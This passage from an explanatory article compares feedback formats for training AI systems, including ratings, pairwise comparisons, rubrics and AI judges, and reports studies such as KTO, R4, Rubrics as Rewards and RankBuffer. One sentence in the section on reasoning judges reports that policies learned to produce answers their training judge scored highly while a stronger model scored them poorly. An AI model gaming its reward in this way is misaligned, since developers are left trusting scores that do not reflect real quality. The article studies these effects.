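Developers can use the weights λ_D and λ_U to emphasize good or bad examples, for instance when they have many more of one kind. If both weights and β are 1, z is 0.5 and r is 1, the loss is 0.38 for a good answer and 0.62 for a bad one. Training would raise the probability of the good answer and lower that of the bad one.

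The curve σ flattens at both ends, so an answer far from the reference point has little effect on training, even when its label suggests that the policy is badly wrong. This can protect the policy from mistaken labels. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy most clearly ranks in the wrong order.

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into a "good" answer, the one people preferred, and a "bad" one. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could still match it with up to 90% of the good answers removed. An even simpler method, a version of PPO with a reward of +1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, matched DPO on every model except the largest.

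These ties are weaker evidence for the smaller models. Up to 7 billion parameters, DPO and the simpler method barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, so there was little difference to detect. However, much of the evaluation relied on GPT-4 comparing outputs, a format that should have favoured DPO if it favoured either method.

The test also meets only part of the standard for a fair comparison of labels, because nobody gave these answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. An answer was labeled "bad" only because it had lost to another, and it might have been quite good. The results show that training doesn't need to keep the two answers in a pair together, but not that a thumbs up from a user is as useful as half of a paid rater's comparison.

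### Equal time on simulated robots

In robot simulations, researchers can spend the same amount of human time on each format and evaluate the resulting policies with a true reward that they hid during training and that depends on neither format. Both are difficult to do with text.

White and colleagues did both in their study of 20 people. To learn from the ratings, the reward model predicts a clip's total reward and rescales it to a number R between 0 and 1. Each grade i covers the range from B_i to B_(i+1), and its probability is proportional to

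e^(−k(R − B_i)(R − B_(i+1)))

A larger k represents more careful raters. The exponent is positive only when R lies inside the grade's range, and it is largest in the middle. With two grades that meet at 0.5 and k set to 30, a clip with an R of 0.6 has a 95% chance of being graded "good". Training adjusts the rewards to make the grades people gave more probable.

Seven people trained a running robot and seven trained a swimming one. Policies trained on ratings did about as well as, or better than, those trained on comparisons. One of the researchers also trained both robots and got consistently better results with ratings, though from a single run each. The remaining six participants taught a robot to do a backflip. Both formats worked, and the researchers thought the best flip learned from ratings looked better, but they knew which format had produced each flip.

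The results varied a lot between participants, and one person's ratings trained a robot that failed completely at running. The advantage of ratings was clearer among the three most successful participants, but the researchers chose these three after seeing the results.

The study may also have understated what ratings can do, because participants had only two grades to choose from. When one of the researchers tried scales with two to eight grades on the running robot, three to seven worked better than two or eight. In simulations with error-free labels, the best number of grades depended on the task. Five or six grades beat comparisons for a walking robot, but for a four-legged one, two or three grades worked best and performance fell as the researchers added more.

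### Using ratings only for their order

The newer method by Kharyal and colleagues, called R4 (short for Ranked Return Regression for RL), doesn't need to place boundaries between grades, because it compares each clip's predicted rank with its grade. Suppose that three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

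A clip's ordinary rank changes only when its predicted reward moves above or below another clip's, so a small change in reward usually provides no training signal about whether it helped. The method therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually as the rewards change. For predicted rewards of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

The researchers prove that, with error-free grades, a reward minimises this loss exactly when it ranks every higher-graded clip above every lower-graded one. White's method also pulls all the clips in a grade towards the middle of that grade's range, which can rule out the true reward when some "good" clips are much better than others.

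In effect, the method turns one person's ratings into many comparisons. 100 ratings spread evenly over five grades yield 4,000 comparisons between clips with different grades. These comparisons aren't independent, because a single mistaken rating affects 80 of them, but they may explain how ratings can do well with so few labels.

Kharyal's team tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks against White's method and three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned faster than all of them on three tasks and reached a higher final score on four. Each method received the same number of labels, so the comparison methods needed twice as many clips judged. In the 2017 ablation by Christiano and colleagues, comparisons worked better than exact scores on robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size. R4 avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the scores.

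But a program supplied all the labels in these tests, without error. R4 also had its own ways of choosing clips and timing the feedback, although it did about as well without them on two of three tasks. When eight people gave ratings, the researchers compared R4 only with White's method. R4 did better than White's method on both tasks, and nearly as well as it had with simulated ratings, but the study doesn't show whether human comparisons would have worked better.

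### Is the Bradley–Terry model necessary?

If order is enough for R4, it may also be enough for a reward model trained on comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that it gives better answers higher rewards. It doesn't need to get the probabilities right, since best-of-n sampling picks the same answer as long as the order of the rewards stays the same.

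The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than an order among answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the work, derives the model from three assumptions: every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal error to each value and picks the answer with the higher total, and the difference between the two errors follows a logistic curve. If the difference follows a bell curve instead, the result is Thurstone's model.

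They propose a simpler method, which labels the winner of each comparison "won" and the loser "lost", then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single answer. The reward is the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability. A good answer may be labeled "lost" because it was compared with an excellent one, but better answers still win more often, so the labels preserve the ranking on average. KTO splits comparisons in much the same way to train a policy.

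Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, using existing reward models as simulated annotators. They used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as the annotators made more mistakes, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about as often as they would if each got about 16% of labels wrong.

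The simulated annotators also made mistakes with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. This should have given the model an advantage, so its success with human data doesn't show that people choose in the way it describes.

Ranking answers correctly is not enough for every kind of training. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose a policy can always give an answer worth 2, or use a riskier approach that gives an answer worth 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The safe approach is better, with an average of 2 against 1.5. A learned reward that scores the three answers 0, 2 and 10 ranks them correctly, but it gives the risky approach an average of 5 against 2 for the safe one. Whitfill and Slocum make the same point about trade-offs between prompts. Sun's experiments didn't test this because they used only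 best-of-n sampling.

They did find that comparing answers to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons could also help put rewards for different prompts on a common scale. But the simulated annotators could score any answer, whereas a person may struggle to judge whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

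## When the criteria are written down or an AI does the judging

The case for comparisons assumes that a person is judging without an agreed standard. Developers can instead write down what a good answer should contain, have a language model do the judging, or both. Comparisons cancel differences in leniency between raters, but those differences mostly disappear if one model scores every answer. Comparisons could still be better, because a judge may detect more when it has both answers, and a scale may be too coarse to record a small difference.

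### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric-based reward works as follows:

1. Before training, a person or a language model writes criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight.
2. The policy answers the prompt.
3. A judge, usually a language model, checks each criterion and records 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.
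4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.

If criterion j has weight w_j and verdict c_j, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σⱼ w_j

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a likely mistake. We can apply these to the four invented answers about why the sky is blue:

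| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids claiming that the sky reflects the sea | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses words a ten-year-old knows | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has no more than 100 words | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

This is direct scoring, because the judge needs only one answer at a time. The developers can also see why D did badly, which a single grade wouldn't show.

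But a rubric brings back part of the problem with hand-written rewards, since it can't reward a merit its author didn't think of. Two answers that meet every criterion both get 1, even if one is much better. Dividing by the total weight also gives every prompt the same maximum, so the weights show which faults matter most within a prompt but not which prompts matter most.

### Rubrics compared with plain scores

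Gunjal's team at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers varied what the judge had to go on, then tested each policy on 1,000 other prompts:

| What the judge had besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score |
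|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics raised the score by 12 points, but a reference answer alone raised it by about 8. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge expert knowledge, whether or not it is in the form of a checklist.

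In these versions, the judge read the whole rubric and chose one overall grade. In the team's larger experiments, this worked better than checking each criterion separately and adding up the weights. Labelling criteria as essential or optional didn't help, as policies scored 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

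HealthBench uses rubrics written by physicians, so it may favour models trained on rubrics. The researchers also trained models on science rubrics and tested them on multiple-choice questions, where this advantage doesn't apply. The relative gain over plain scoring was smaller there, at most 7% compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

None of these policies trained against a reward model learned from comparisons, so the study doesn't show that rubrics are better than the InstructGPT approach. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) ran a related test at Meta without written rubrics. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,000 open-ended prompts. In one version, an untrained copy of the same model reasoned about the answers before judging them. In two others, the rewards came from preference-trained reward models with 8 billion parameters.

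The policy trained with the AI judge won 8.5% of comparisons on the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 6.0% and 4.3% for the other two policies. On creative writing it won 14.7%, between their 8.4% and 15.8%. A small judge that had not been trained on human comparisons for this task was therefore competitive with much larger reward models. But it also judged answers in pairs, so the result supports AI judges rather than direct scoring.

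Rubric training can also improve one ability while weakening another. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested Rubicon-Preview, a model that other developers had trained with rubrics. The model did better than its base model on several open-ended benchmarks but worse on two tests of following exact instructions.

A better judge does not guarantee a better policy either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a smaller judge's scores agreed with a large model's, which they treated as correct. Rubrics written by the large model raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.42 to 0.61. After the smaller judge had trained on the large model's scores, rubrics raised alpha only from 0.88 to 0.90. Policies trained against the judge with rubrics still learned to produce answers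 that it scored highly but the large model scored poorly.

### What distracts an AI judge

When an AI judge compares two answers, an irrelevant difference between them can decide the result. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open-weight models as judges. They rewrote the losing answer in pairs of chatbot answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers, but in 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost equal effects.

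This test measures how often verdicts change, which doesn't establish accuracy because the first verdict may have been wrong. A second test had a clear standard, since each prompt came with three formatting rules that a program could check. The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed those rules. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the scoring judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, while the comparing judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time.

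The researchers then made the worse answer in each pair more assertive. Judges that compared answers became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while judges that scored answers directly were almost unaffected. Direct scoring therefore has an advantage when the criterion is clear and style is irrelevant. The evidence for other tasks is more limited, because the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first and the controlled test covered only formatting.

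Giving equal scores is the right response to answers of equal quality, but it becomes a fault when one answer is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a judge used only about 20 different scores, so that among four answers the highest score was almost always a tie. The researchers then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both formats:

| | Scores from 0 to 100 | Direct comparison |
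|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Picks the better answer, with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of this gap comes from ties. On the pairs where the scores differed, the higher score went to the better answer about 76% of the time, compared with about 82% for comparisons that produced a winner. The pairs with different scores were probably easier than average, so the remaining gap may understate the advantage of comparing.

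A more capable judge doesn't necessarily use a scale better. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two AI judges assessed descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The stronger judge ranked the descriptions more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it gave so many of them a 0 or a 9.

Sometimes direct scores are in a sensible order but in the wrong part of the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that AI reviewers seemed to match human scores better when they compared papers than when they scored them directly, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for where each method placed its scores. Developers can correct misplaced scores afterwards, unlike tied scores, which leave no order to recover.

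Presentation order is another source of error, because some judges tend to favour the first answer they read and others the second. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judgments. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, this happened in 8% of cases with one Llama model and 11% with another.

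Scoring with a rubric has a similar problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges tend to choose grades listed at particular positions in the rubric, much as they might favour option B in a multiple-choice test. When a judge scores several criteria together, the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Averaging the scores over a few random orders reduces the error for most models.

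Giving a judge a reference answer can make its scores more accurate without having it compare the policy's answers directly. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), models graded answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether the higher grade went to the answer people preferred. A reference answer raised the average accuracy of 11 open-weight judges from 67.8% to 73.6%, but raised that of two stronger GPT judges only from 80.0% to 81.7%.

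### Why training may need only the order

Tied scores cause particular trouble in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the program standardises their rewards, as developers can do with one rater's scores. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and answers with below-average rewards less probable.

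Suppose a judge gives seven answers a 7 and the eighth an 8. GRPO converts these scores to −0.35 for each of the seven and +2.47 for the eighth. It would produce the same values if the seven answers had received a 2 and the eighth a 9. GRPO therefore discards how good the answers are and how far apart they are, both of which a rating can express. It also magnifies a one-point difference that may be due to chance, and if all eight scores are equal, the model learns nothing from them.

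*RankBuffer* (2026) tested whether ranking gives GRPO a better signal when the judge already has a rubric. For each of 1,000 prompts, the program keeps a short list of earlier answers, initially four, ordered by quality. The judge decides where each new answer belongs in this list, and ranks new answers against each other only if they belong in the same place. With eight answers, the rewards run in equal steps from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best.

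The researchers compared this with five algorithms that used direct scores, keeping the policy, judge and rubrics the same. Ranking did better than all five on four open-ended benchmarks, with an average of 57.3 compared with 53.4 for the best of the five. Comparing answers therefore still helped in this experiment, even with a written standard. But the model that judged the answers in training also judged all four benchmarks, and two of these, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measure how often one answer beats another.

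Aggarwal and colleagues also varied the format, again with Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge:

| How the judge saw the eight answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each with the same randomly chosen answer | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| In all possible pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| In all possible groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

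Comparing every pair of answers worked better than scoring each answer on its own, but it required at least 28 judgements per prompt instead of 8. The researchers didn't test whether scoring each answer several times and averaging the scores would have worked as well. The benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, again measured the result by comparing answers.

The extra judging can make training much slower. Liu and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, training took about six times as long with a judge that compares answers as with one that scores them. RankBuffer avoids most of the extra judging by reusing old answers. Over a full training run, it called the judge about 36,900 times, only 15% more than the 32,000 calls needed to score each answer once, although each call was longer.

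### Keeping comparisons throughout training

InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons but gave each answer a separate reward during reinforcement learning. Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, removed this step. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the reward is the probability that the policy's answer beats a fixed reference answer:

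1. Before reinforcement learning, a fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and an ordinary reward model picks the best as the reference.
2. The policy writes a new answer.
3. A judge reads the prompt with both answers and estimates the probability that the new one is better. It does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders.
4. The average of the two probabilities becomes the reward, and PPO trains the policy on it with a KL penalty.

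If the judge gives the new answer a 0.8 chance of being better when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, the reward is the average, 0.75. If the two answers are identical, any preference for a position cancels out and the reward is exactly 0.5.

The judge is a language model that says yes or no when asked whether one answer is better than another. It learned from 261,760 human comparisons, each shown in both orders, with a penalty for inconsistent verdicts. After training, its accuracy on unfamiliar prompts still depended on the order, at 74.4% in one and 70.5% in the other.

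Xu and colleagues justify this design by arguing that a language model has already learned to read and answer questions, so asking it a yes-or-no question makes better use of its training than asking it for a bare number. They also argue that ordinary rewards are poorly calibrated across prompts. If rewards vary much more for one prompt than for another, the first prompt can dominate training.

A win probability lies between 0 and 1, and it levels off as an answer improves. On the Bradley–Terry curve, increasing the reward gap from 0 to 1 raises the probability of winning by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 4 to 5 raises it by only 1. The policy therefore gains little from raising the reward of an answer that already beats the reference, which should reduce the incentive to exploit small errors in the reward.

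The comparing judge was more accurate than an ordinary reward model on ByteDance's own data (69.5% against 65.8%) and on unfamiliar prompts (74.4% against 70.9%), but no better on RewardBench. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with each method. On internal tests, the pairwise version scored higher than ordinary PPO overall (52.3 against 50.9), on instruction following (49.1 against 47.4) and on language tasks (48.2 against 45.2). On eight public benchmarks, it did better on six and slightly worse on two.

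These gains are modest, and comparison may not be the only cause. The new judge had a reference answer, which also helps judges that give scores, and it was a different kind of model from the ordinary reward model. A fairer test would give a scoring judge the same reference answer.

The quality of the reference mattered too. In tests with a smaller policy, the overall score was 39.2 when the reference was a single random answer and 41.7 when it was the best of 30. It fell to 41.2 with the best of 50, probably because the reward model that picked the reference made more mistakes when it had more answers to choose from.

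The pairwise reward is easier to keep on a common scale. But like other rewards learned from plain comparisons, it measures how reliably an answer wins, not how much the win matters.

### What developers use, and where people come in

Technical reports on recent open-weight models describe several combinations of these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that its developers no longer use conventional reward models for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Instead, they prepare training data with rubrics and use the policy itself as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its answers, and the developers report needing only a small, varied set of human annotations.

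*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference, much as in ByteDance's framework, and lowers the reward for excessive length. For research reports, the same developers instead have a judge mark each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) keeps the older approach of training a Bradley–Terry reward model on human comparisons.

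*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as models whose developers use rubric-like criteria. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role play include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over a long dialogue. The survey notes that developers often document these practices only in part, so it is hard to tell how much of the final reward comes from rubrics.

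People still have to decide what counts as a good answer. They can write the criteria themselves, supply reference answers from which a model writes them, or compare answers and leave the criteria to be inferred. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies the last approach to long research reports, using human comparisons to help produce a standard for direct scoring.

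People also need to check the judge. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 health questions with answers that medical practitioners had approved, and made a deliberately worse version of each answer. They then tested whether AI judges scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, especially the smaller ones, and rubrics written from reference answers helped more than those written without them. A check like this can show that a judge misses known faults, but neither a rubric nor a comparison will expose a fault that can't be detected from the answer.
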